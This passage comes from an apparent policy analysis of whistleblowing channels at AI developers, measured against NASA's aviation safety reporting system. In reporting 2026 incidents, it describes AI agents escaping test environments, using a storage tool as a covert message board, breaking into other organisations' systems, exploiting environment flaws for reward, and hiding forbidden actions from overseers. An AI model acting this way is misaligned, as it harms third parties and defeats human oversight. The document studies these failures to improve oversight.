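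| Breaking the law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breaking the company's public safety framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Credible safety concerns that may break no policy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure to lower safety standards or suppress concerns | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading outsiders about what an AI system can do | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, no technical protection specified | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection |

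Based on these answers, xAI's policy would not cover the engineer's concern unless the open connection broke a law. The other three companies would accept the concern.

The answers are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders could check few of them because only OpenAI had published a dedicated policy. There is some reason to doubt the answers. All four companies chose the strongest option on independence, saying that their whistleblowing function could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without asking permission. But AIWI read OpenAI's 2024 policy, then in force, and found that the company's lawyers controlled the process and that nothing in the text showed oversight by the board.

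OpenAI's answers about reporting outside the company are the most relevant to a possible equivalent of NASA's role in receiving reports. The institute asked whether policies protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose "full" protection, but in its note it mentioned only government agencies that enforce the law. OpenAI also said its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures, with exceptions for reports to regulators.

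The 2026 policy is clearer. Staff are always free to go to an outside authority without telling the company, and OpenAI's definition of an authority includes regulators, the police, legislatures and any government body legally authorised to receive reports. A public agency that collected reports as NASA does would therefore qualify if a statute gave it that role, but a charity like CHIRP probably would not. OpenAI told the institute in 2025 that staff could report to an external or independent third party, but the 2026 policy names no such recipient apart from the authorities. An engineer who sent technical details of a test environment to a charity would be relying on the company's goodwill.

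### California's SB 53

California went further than company promises in September 2025 by enacting the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). An analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that the act contained the first whistleblower protection for AI in any American state.

SB 53 protects staff against retaliation, gives them a right to report to officials and requires companies to offer an anonymous internal channel. AIWI lists four further duties that OpenAI's policy does not expressly accept, though the company may carry them out in practice:

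- The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported while it investigates.
- It must report on whistleblowing to its officers and directors every quarter.
- It must notify staff of their rights every year and keep the notice on display.
- It must have a separate route for reports that accuse senior leaders.

The first two duties address the most common complaint among British rail workers who use CIRAS, which is that their employer's response was unsatisfactory. If the team with the open connection put off the repair for a year, the engineer would get a dozen updates on the stalled investigation, and the directors would hear about it too.

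The law gives these rights only to "covered employees", whom AIWI describes as those responsible for addressing critical safety risks. The engineer might be covered if testing agents is part of the job, but a technician who maintains the network and happens to find the same fault might not be. ASRS does not limit reporting by job responsibility. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, defined employees more broadly and protected a wider range of information, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

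OpenAI does not limit its anonymous line to covered employees, and AIWI took this as a sign that the company regards its whole staff as covered. That reading is generous, and it may not bind a court in a later dispute between the company and an employee.

Staff who want to go outside the company can contact the California Attorney General. According to OpenAI, the Attorney General's hotline takes reports of possible violations of the law, including failures to comply with SB 53, and of "potentially catastrophic safety issues". Staff can therefore report a danger that breaks no rule only if it is very serious. The engineer would have to argue that an agent using the connection could cause a catastrophe, whereas a pilot can report a misprinted chart without making such an argument.

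The Attorney General both receives reports and enforces the law, the same conflict of roles that led the FAA to turn to NASA in 1975. Pilots feared that the FAA would punish them, whereas the Attorney General would more naturally act against the company, so an engineer who reports has less to fear personally. But the report could start a legal action against the engineer's own team over something its members regard as a small oversight, and many people would hesitate to do that to colleagues they like.

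### Federal law and the bill in Congress

Outside California, an engineer depends mainly on laws written for other purposes. Federal rules forbid companies to retaliate against staff who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, but a safety concern may involve no wrongdoing. The protections for people who expose financial irregularities could help if the concern can be made to fit them. An engineer might argue, for instance, that the company misled investors by telling them its tests were isolated.

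Staff who follow their employer's advice can miss out on these financial protections. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court held that the Act's ban on retaliation does not protect someone who has reported only to their employer. OpenAI encourages staff to raise concerns internally first, and an engineer who did only that would not have Dodd-Frank's protection if the company retaliated.

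Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with some bipartisan support, to protect AI staff under federal law. The protection such a law offers depends largely on how it defines the risks that staff may disclose. Iskander Haykel, an analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that a law based on breaches of existing rules might not protect someone who warns of a catastrophe that no rule anticipates. A law covering dangers to public health would be broader, but he doubted that it would clearly cover newer risks such as highly persuasive AI systems.

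Congress had not passed the bill by January 2026. Transformer had called new federal protection unlikely in the short term, because the Trump administration was more interested in stopping states from regulating AI. A federal law that overrode state rules could remove California's protection for staff without replacing it, depending on its wording.

The Information, a technology news publication, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections on the ground that they could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic openly supported SB 53, and it eventually backed SB 1047 while criticising that bill's whistleblower provisions. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, because a useful report about the open connection would have to describe how the company tests its models, which would interest a competitor. ASRS faced a milder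 version of this problem, and keeps airlines' names out of its database.

### The European Union

European staff have broader legal protection. The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive covers people who report potential breaches of EU law, even if they are unsure whether the law applies. According to OpenAI's summary for its own staff, it also covers former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders. The directive protects people who go public, including through the press, if the company or an authority failed to act within the legal time limit, if the public faces imminent danger, or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

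The EU's AI Act added protections for people who work with AI companies. In November 2025 the EU also launched an online tool that lets them report securely to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models.

An engineer in Dublin or Paris could use this tool without telling the company. Like California's hotline, though, it sends reports to an enforcer, and the directive protects reports about breaches of law. The engineer would need some reason to think that leaving a test environment open to the internet broke the AI Act or another European rule. An engineer at the same company in San Francisco would have an additional difficulty, because OpenAI applies its EU appendix only in member states where it has at least 50 employees.

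### Advice from AIWI and Psst

Two non-profits help individuals but don't run reporting schemes. AIWI, based in Germany, puts staff in touch with specialist organisations and lawyers who work for free, and offers grants towards legal defence. Its firmest advice is to talk to an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern, even internally. Psst, co-founded by the lawyer Jennifer Gibson, supports whistleblowers in the technology industry and helped review AIWI's assessment of OpenAI.

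AIWI's most unusual service, Third Opinion, is for people who are unsure whether they have a concern. Someone inside a company asks a question anonymously, without disclosing confidential information, and AIWI and the questioner together choose independent experts to answer it. The engineer could ask how much damage an agent with a given ability could do through a given kind of connection. The answer might be reassuring and spare a colleague an awkward accusation, or it might be alarming, which would give the engineer an argument to use at work.

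But the answer goes only to the engineer. AIWI describes no service that raises a hazard with the developer on an employee's behalf, as CHIRP does with airlines, or that looks for patterns in similar questions from several companies. Keeping confidential information out of the question makes the service legally safer but limits what the experts can tell from it.

### SAFE: a reporting scheme for companies

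The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the proposal closest to ASRS in its stated aims. The Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft on 4 August 2026, a week after the chip maker Nvidia launched the alliance. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Hugging Face had an obvious interest because OpenAI's models had broken into its servers the month before. When the draft came out, the alliance had more than 120 members, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

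*Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), from the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects that competing companies share, argues that companies investigate AI incidents internally and that what they learn stays with them. NASA drew a similar conclusion from TWA Flight 514. Members of SAFE, the proposed exchange, would report incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them, without assigning blame.

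#### What members would have to do

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft would require members to report when an AI system gets into someone else's computers without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no authority to be there. Members would also report certain near misses. Believing that a test was a simulation would not excuse a company from reporting, because under the draft "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

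Members would follow a timetable, which Cybersecurity Dive and Axios describe:

| When | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the organisations affected |
| Within 72 hours | Tells customers about any credible exposure of their data |
| Within four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| Within 30 days | Publishes a preliminary account, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
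| Within 90 days | Reports on what it has done to fix the problem |

They would also preserve evidence, such as an agent's instructions, permissions and record of actions. In an incident like Anthropic's, investigators could use this evidence to see when the agent left the test environment and which safeguard should have stopped it.

SAFE would then turn its findings into tests and settings that other companies could adopt. For cases in which an AI system accidentally reaches real computers, the draft's possible recommendations include blocking all outgoing connections unless someone has approved them and automatically stopping an agent if its permitted scope is uncertain, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026). The first measure would probably have blocked the engineer's connection. SAFE would go further than NASA, which passes hazards on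 and leaves the recipient to work out a remedy.

#### How far it resembles ASRS

Both the Linux Foundation and Nvidia cite ASRS as a model but describe it inaccurately. The foundation calls ASRS a system to "analyze and respond to flight accidents", but NASA hands accident reports to other agencies. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software that surrounds an agent and monitors what it does would serve as the "flight recorder". ASRS relies on accounts from the people involved, not on flight recorders.

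SAFE is closer to the aviation industry's pooled safety data, to which airlines contribute as companies, and to accident investigation. Those are valuable, as the radar records near Reagan National Airport showed. But SAFE would receive incident reports from companies about events in their own systems. The open connection in the example would reach the exchange only if the engineer persuaded the company to report it, the company was a member, and the draft's definition of a near miss included a fault that no agent had yet used. The proposed membership includes independent security researchers, so some individuals might take part, but it would not help an employee whose company prefers to keep quiet.

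Axios reports that the draft has no formal safe harbour, so members would not be shielded from liability for what they disclosed. Julien Soriano of Nvidia said that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. This may be true of security firms, which have long shared warnings about attacks. It is less clear that a developer would volunteer evidence that its own model had broken into a customer's system when regulators and the customer could use whatever became public against the developer.

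A reader of Accascina's CircleID essay objected that pilots file partly because a report limits their punishment, and that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies the same deal. The reader added that air traffic controllers can see a mistake that a pilot doesn't report, but the public learns of many AI failures only when a company discloses them. This is a good objection, because the FAA's waiver is worth having because the FAA might find out anyway, and a developer that expects nobody to find out gains little from any waiver. Accascina conceded the point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record, which does not exist now.

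Accascina's own criticism concerned governance. The Linux Foundation promises that no single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings, and under the draft, government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". This would keep enforcement agencies from running the scheme, as pilots' associations wanted in 1975. But no public institution would take the role that NASA has in aviation, so the companies that report would also run the scheme. Accascina worried that lessons might stay within the membership. He proposed that reports be confidential and lessons public by default, with narrow and temporary exceptions, and that the company involved not be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

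The Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation's governance on 2 September 2026. SAFE was still a proposal then, and the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments.

### The channels compared with ASRS

The table compares the channels with the functions of ASRS. The Attorney General and the EU tool are independent of the employer, but reports made to them go to an enforcer. The channels that don't involve enforcers either belong to the employer, rely on the employer to file, or give advice without passing on information about the hazard.

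| Channel | Independent of the employer? | Independent of the enforcer? | Takes concerns short of a breach? | Protects the reporter? | Publishes lessons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Yes, though most reports now come through employers' systems | Yes | Yes | Removes names, and the FAA limits its use of reports and its penalties | Yes |
| OpenAI's Integrity Line | No | Separate from regulators, but the company can discipline staff | Yes | Anonymity, and a company promise that may not be enforceable | No |
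| California Attorney General | Yes | No | Only potentially catastrophic dangers | State law, for covered employees | Takes reports for enforcement |
| EU whistleblower tool | Yes | No | Mainly potential breaches of EU law | A secure channel and EU law | Takes reports for enforcement |
| AIWI's Third Opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anonymity, but no legal protection | No, the answer goes to the person who asked |
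| SAFE (draft) | Partly, since companies file the reports and run the scheme | Yes, agencies only observe | Certain near misses | Takes no reports from staff as such, and gives companies no safe harbour | Planned, subject to security and legal limits |

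## What internal channels at AI developers miss

The argument for giving staff at AI developers an outside recipient for their safety reports, as pilots have in NASA, has four premises:

1. Staff know of risks that outsiders do not.
2. Internal channels fail to bring some of these risks to light, or bring them to light and fail to settle them.
3. Staff would report these risks to an outside recipient that protected them.
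4. The recipient could use the reports to reduce the risks.

The argument fails if any of these is false. Most of the evidence on the first two comes from 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments and journalists, lawmakers and the companies looked for earlier warnings.

An internal channel can miss a risk in three ways. Suppose again that an engineer finds an open internet connection in a test environment that should be offline. The engineer may be too frightened to report it. Or the engineer may report it, and the team may put off the repair until after a launch. Or the company may close the connection the same day, while a competitor keeps testing its agents with the same fault. In the first case the engineer needs protection, and in the second the engineer needs somebody who can press the managers to act. In the third, the competitor only needs to hear about the fault,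 and the company could pass that on without any employee taking a risk.

### What staff know that outsiders do not

OpenAI's technical report on the July attack on Hugging Face lists several signs that only insiders could have seen. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using a software storage tool as an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to agents using the same message board. On-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for exploiting weaknesses in their environment when their proper tools did not work.

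Organisations cannot be relied on to notice when AI models break into their systems. Two of the three that Anthropic's models broke into had detected nothing, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Hugging Face did detect an intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without naming a culprit, five days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

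Staff also know about design decisions long before the public does. During the summer of 2026, workers at several AI companies discussed plans for models that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. The public heard on 1 September, when The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used such a technique.

Staff don't know everything that happens in their own systems, and no reporting channel can pass on what nobody has noticed. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies’ systems during testing* that the earliest of three incidents at Anthropic dated from April, but the company did not notice any of them until late July. Records of the incidents existed, but nobody had looked at them. A later review at OpenAI also found cases of unauthorised internet access that the company had missed. Similarly, radar near Reagan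 National Airport recorded far more close encounters than pilots reported.

For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to radar is software that monitors their actions. On 29 October OpenAI said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI had already studied that attack closely, so the test is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one.

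Outsiders sometimes find weaknesses first. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems with help from one of Anthropic's models. The first premise therefore holds for risks that somebody inside has seen or judged, such as weak monitoring or an alarm that colleagues dismissed. It is weaker for faults that show up only in logs or that a skilled intruder could find from outside.

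### Risks that nobody voices

An employee who keeps quiet about a concern leaves no record, so the evidence that internal channels miss such concerns is indirect. Much of it is about the contracts that AI staff sign.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out, and that whistleblower laws were of little use because the dangers they had in mind were not yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused that year to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

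A similar dispute broke out at Google DeepMind in autumn 2026. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's military work and that her contract barred her from criticising the company for life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just left, published the clause from his own agreement the same day. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that staff in Britain then checked their contracts, that some found the same clause, and that dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October a Google executive told them that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Existing contracts have not changed, but a spokesperson said on 3 November that contracts for new hires no longer extended the ban beyond their employment.

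British law already voids such a clause insofar as it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, for example about a crime or a danger to health and safety. An engineer in London might therefore be free to report a dangerous test environment, but people who haven't asked a lawyer may not know that. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that one employee suspected the company kept an unenforceable clause "to basically intimidate people".

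Both episodes are weaker evidence of silence inside the companies than they first appear. The agreements restrict what staff say to the public, but they don't stop an engineer from telling a manager about an open connection. They mainly keep outsiders who could press the company to act from learning about risks it already knows about. Some DeepMind staff learned of the clause only in October 2026, so it can't have kept them quiet before then.

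Most testimony about fear inside AI companies is second-hand. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, one of them, Tomek Korbak, said that former colleagues were now "afraid of raising safety concerns". Korbak has a dispute with the company, and those colleagues have not spoken for themselves, though people who were afraid would be unlikely to.

However, a good deal of evidence suggests that staff at AI developers already voice safety concerns openly. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", one colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." A New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, based on interviews with a dozen employees of AI companies, describes staff pressing top executives to pause development. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Julie Steele of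 OpenAI posted warnings under their own names, as did Kirsch while he still worked at Google DeepMind. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold their companies to their safety commitments.

Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to slow the pace of AI development. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which she guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees. That is a large minority to sign a demand their employers might dislike.

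The petitions and posts are mostly opinions about the industry, which are safer to publish than facts about one company's systems. Hubinger wrote that there was a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, but that reveals nothing about how Anthropic runs its tests. An engineer reporting the open connection would have to describe the test environment, and might also embarrass the colleagues who built it. The petitions and posts show that many AI staff are willing to express alarming opinions, but not whether they would report a specific fault.

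The evidence from AI developers comes from people who chose to speak, so nobody can use it to estimate how often staff leave safety problems unreported. Researchers got such a rate for European pilots by asking them what they had left unreported. The nine in ten staff who did not sign the petition may have disagreed with it, never seen it or been afraid to sign. A much better test would be an anonymous survey asking a random sample of staff whether they had ever kept a safety problem to themselves, and why.

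### Risks that staff raise and managers leave alone

The evidence for the second kind of miss is stronger, because a warning leaves a record. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next carried its article under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The employees say that the company added no safeguards in response. They also say that for months colleagues had asked about weak monitoring and about flaws in the software that OpenAI used for day-to-day safety, and that managers dismissed the questions or acted too slowly.

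An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but acknowledged "a need to move faster". OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

The two employees had pointed to a gap in monitoring that the executives could have checked at the time, so their warning was not a lucky guess about Hugging Face. Hindsight does make the company look worse, because a business of that size must receive many warnings, and reporters who search after an attack will find the ones that came true.

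The staff who gave the warning had already reached the executives with the power to act, so a better hotline would not have helped them. OpenAI's published process for safety concerns checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. That test would probably have been met here, since the executives had the warning and chose to keep to the schedule. British rail workers often turn to CIRAS at the same point, after the people in charge have heard a concern and not acted on it.

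In late September 2026, OpenAI made the opposite choice and said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. It had already paused training of its most advanced models after one of them got past new safeguards and reached the internet. The decision not to release Astra is the best evidence that an internal channel can work. But OpenAI made it after two months of public scandal, while Alabama's attorney general was investigating the Hugging Face attack and members of Congress were demanding answers. The executives who dismissed the earlier emails faced none of that pressure. No one knows whether staff concerns would carry as much weight once the attention fades.

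OpenAI was also slow with outsiders. Its head of information security first told Hacktron it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, and later apologised. In September another group of researchers reported a serious flaw in ChatGPT through the company's official programme, where the report languished. It reached the right engineers only after one of the researchers, Patrick Wardle, directly contacted friends at the company and the head of information security. This suggests that OpenAI lacked attention and willingness to act more than it lacked people ready to report problems.

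### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and had publicly criticised the company or the industry. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

Today's leading models reason in a written chain of thought, which people can read to see what a model is planning. In 2025 Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging developers to preserve it. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide more of this reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and colleagues had written a similar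 proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent it to Greenblatt, without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak exchanged messages with him through OpenAI's own system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

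Within weeks of The Information's story about Astra, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later the company called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. They gave different accounts of the reasons they heard:

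| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and told the executive within minutes of opening the message by mistake |

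All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they received no written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. Greenblatt denies giving reporters anything confidential. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). He later said that part of him wished the cause had been only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia" (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

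OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. They said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' open letter. They also said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email. If Wang has correctly reported what she heard, that makes her dismissal hard to explain.

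OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, and an employer with good evidence might do the same. The Signal messages were set to disappear, so outsiders may never be able to check what they contained.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. One set asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. The lawmakers also noted that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar, on 31 August, had not mentioned the two employees who warned about monitoring.

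People who suspect retaliation point to earlier cases. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, and that the real reason was that he took security concerns to the board. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It alleged misconduct, which she denies, and said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection. These cases are weaker evidence of retaliation than they seem, because in a company where many people voice concerns, some of those dismissed for other reasons will also have voiced one.

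The case is mixed evidence about internal channels. The researchers' concern about hidden reasoning reached the chief scientist and a board member, and OpenAI's leaders say they agree that the industry must preserve the ability to monitor its models. Yet Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that the company adopted a design that lets a model think for longer before it writes each piece of its chain of thought. Management seems to have heard the objection and accepted the trade-off anyway, which would make this a disagreement over strategy. Reporting systems like ASRS exist mainly for unintended hazards.

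The dismissals probably matter more for what other employees do next. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have every reason to deny it, so staff cannot learn much from the denial. An engineer at OpenAI who is deciding whether to speak up does not know what, if anything, the three did wrong.

The researchers also say that the rules were unclear. According to Financial Express, their letter describes internal policies taking shape during the Hugging Face investigation and asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI maintains that its policies were clear. Pilots don't face this problem, because the FAA has told them all in writing that they may report to NASA.

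### Risks that stay inside one company

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own logs. "In response to this incident," Anthropic wrote, "we began a large-scale retrospective review" of its cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, and on 30 July (31 July according to SiliconANGLE) reported three in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) reports that a wider search in September covered about 481 million transcripts and brought the number of tests in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet to four, all built by the same outside partner.

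The second search was about 3,400 times larger than the first and found one more case. Anthropic could therefore have found most of the problem in little more than a week at any time since April, but it had no reason to look until a competitor gave it one.

The two companies' failures had different causes. OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's models did not try to escape. They had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular, and they got into other systems by simple means such as guessing weak passwords. A detailed account of OpenAI's flaw would not have helped Anthropic find its own problem. Anthropic needed only the general lesson that a test environment may be less sealed than its designers believe.

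In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Meta also said that its models had broken into real systems during testing, and Google has disclosed a similar incident. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted both companies to look. The timing is consistent with that but does not establish it, whereas Anthropic's statement does in its own case.

AI staff talk across company lines. Leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta co-wrote the 2025 paper on chains of thought, and Greenblatt's proposal moved from a non-profit into an OpenAI chat channel within weeks. After the July disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do. These contacts spread ideas about safety well but did not spread news of faults in testing, or at least not in a form that made anyone check. Coxon, who worked at Anthropic, said METR's public report on OpenAI's agents had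 shocked him.

In late May, OpenAI's team saw agents in a supposedly closed test reach the internet. If an anonymous notice describing this had gone round the industry in early June, it could not have prevented Anthropic's first incident in April, but it might have led Anthropic to find that incident several weeks sooner. It might also have changed nothing. Anthropic searched its logs after a break-in that made headlines around the world, and an anonymous report of a near miss is much easier to set aside. United had set aside even a first-hand report of the descent that later destroyed TWA Flight 514.

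The companies could send each other such notices without involving individual staff, as they would under the proposed SAFE exchange. But a company reports only what it recognises as an incident. In June OpenAI's on-call staff judged that the evaluation didn't need to stop, and a company that sees no reason to stop a test is unlikely to warn its competitors about it. Someone on the team that had seen agents on the internet in May might have judged differently, and if there had been an outside recipient, they could have reported it without waiting for the company to agree.

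## Whether staff would report to an outside body

An outside body can help only if someone at a developer like OpenAI is willing to report to it. Aviation staff send NASA many reports, and pilots do so partly because the FAA offers them something in return. A regulator could not make the same offer to staff at AI developers, because they have more reason to fear their employer than the regulator.

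### Why the FAA's offer would not work for AI staff

A pilot who strays into closed airspace may be punished even without reporting it, because a controller may have told the FAA. If the pilot sees a one-in-ten chance of a 30-day suspension, staying silent means losing an average of three days of flying. Filling out NASA's form takes half an hour and removes most of that risk if the pilot qualifies for the waiver, so reporting is safer.

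Unlike a pilot who reports their own mistake, an engineer who finds an open internet connection in a test environment did not cause the fault. The engineer will therefore not be punished for staying silent and is at risk only after reporting it. A regulator's offer to waive penalties would not help. The engineer needs a promise that they will not lose their job for reporting, and only the employer can make that promise unless a legislature imposes it.

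A bargain like the FAA's would suit an engineer who had left the connection open by mistake and feared being found out from the logs. But the employer would still have to waive the penalty, as American airlines do in the programmes they run with their unions and the FAA.

Staff at AI developers can lose a great deal if their employer retaliates against them. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), AIWI's July guide to drafting legislation, cites self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it (roughly $245,000 to $320,000) in shares or similar rights. Many AI staff in the United States are also not citizens and can lose their visas if they are dismissed, which makes it hard to stay and contest the dismissal.

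Some punishments would be hard to prove. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an anonymous survey in which one AI employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another believed that going to the government would have breached confidentiality agreements. The paper argues for a new law and gives three quotations but no figures, so it isn't evidence of how common these fears are. In aviation, the FAA can promise not to impose a suspension because that is a formal act, but a promise not to leave someone out of the next interesting project would be very hard to enforce.

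People also report for reasons other than self-protection. British cabin crew write to CHIRP even though it cannot waive penalties. Ganz and Koch cite research from other industries in which whistleblowers exposed 40 per cent of frauds and internal audits exposed 16.5 per cent. But fraud has a culprit, and people who report it can be paid under the Dodd-Frank Act. Few people will feel as strongly about a well-meaning colleague's mistake, such as forgetting to close a connection.

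### How many people could have written the report

Without a waiver, AI staff would depend more than pilots do on the recipient keeping their names secret. Those names would also be harder to keep secret, because far fewer people could have written each report.

Pilots complained to NASA about the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in late 2018. A journalist who had studied the reports told Texas Standard that NASA removed the pilot's name, the airline, the city and the exact date. The reports still gave the month and the aircraft type. According to CNN (2019), Southwest had 34 of these aircraft and American had 24. Any of thousands of pilots could have written such a report. Under the terms that pilots' associations accepted in 1975, NASA would also have removed the aircraft type, and journalists could not have found the reports by searching for the MAX.

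Now suppose that an AI model hides a forbidden action from its overseers during a test, and an employee reports this to an outside body. The body removes the employee's name and asks the company about the result. The company can narrow down the author from what it already knows:

| What the company knows | People who could have written the report |
|---|---|
| Eight people ran the test or saw the result | 8 |
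| Access logs show that five of them had not opened the result when the report arrived | 3 |
| One of the other three had argued for delaying the model's release | 3, with one obvious suspect |

The company can do harm without identifying the person who made the report. If it picks one of the three at random and quietly moves them to other work, it will punish someone who didn't report two times out of three. Ganz and Koch would extend legal protection to people whom an employer merely believes to be whistleblowers.

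The body could also remove the model, the test and the date from a report. This would protect the author, but the company would learn only that some model had hidden something, which would be nearly useless for fixing the fault.

#### Ways to widen the group

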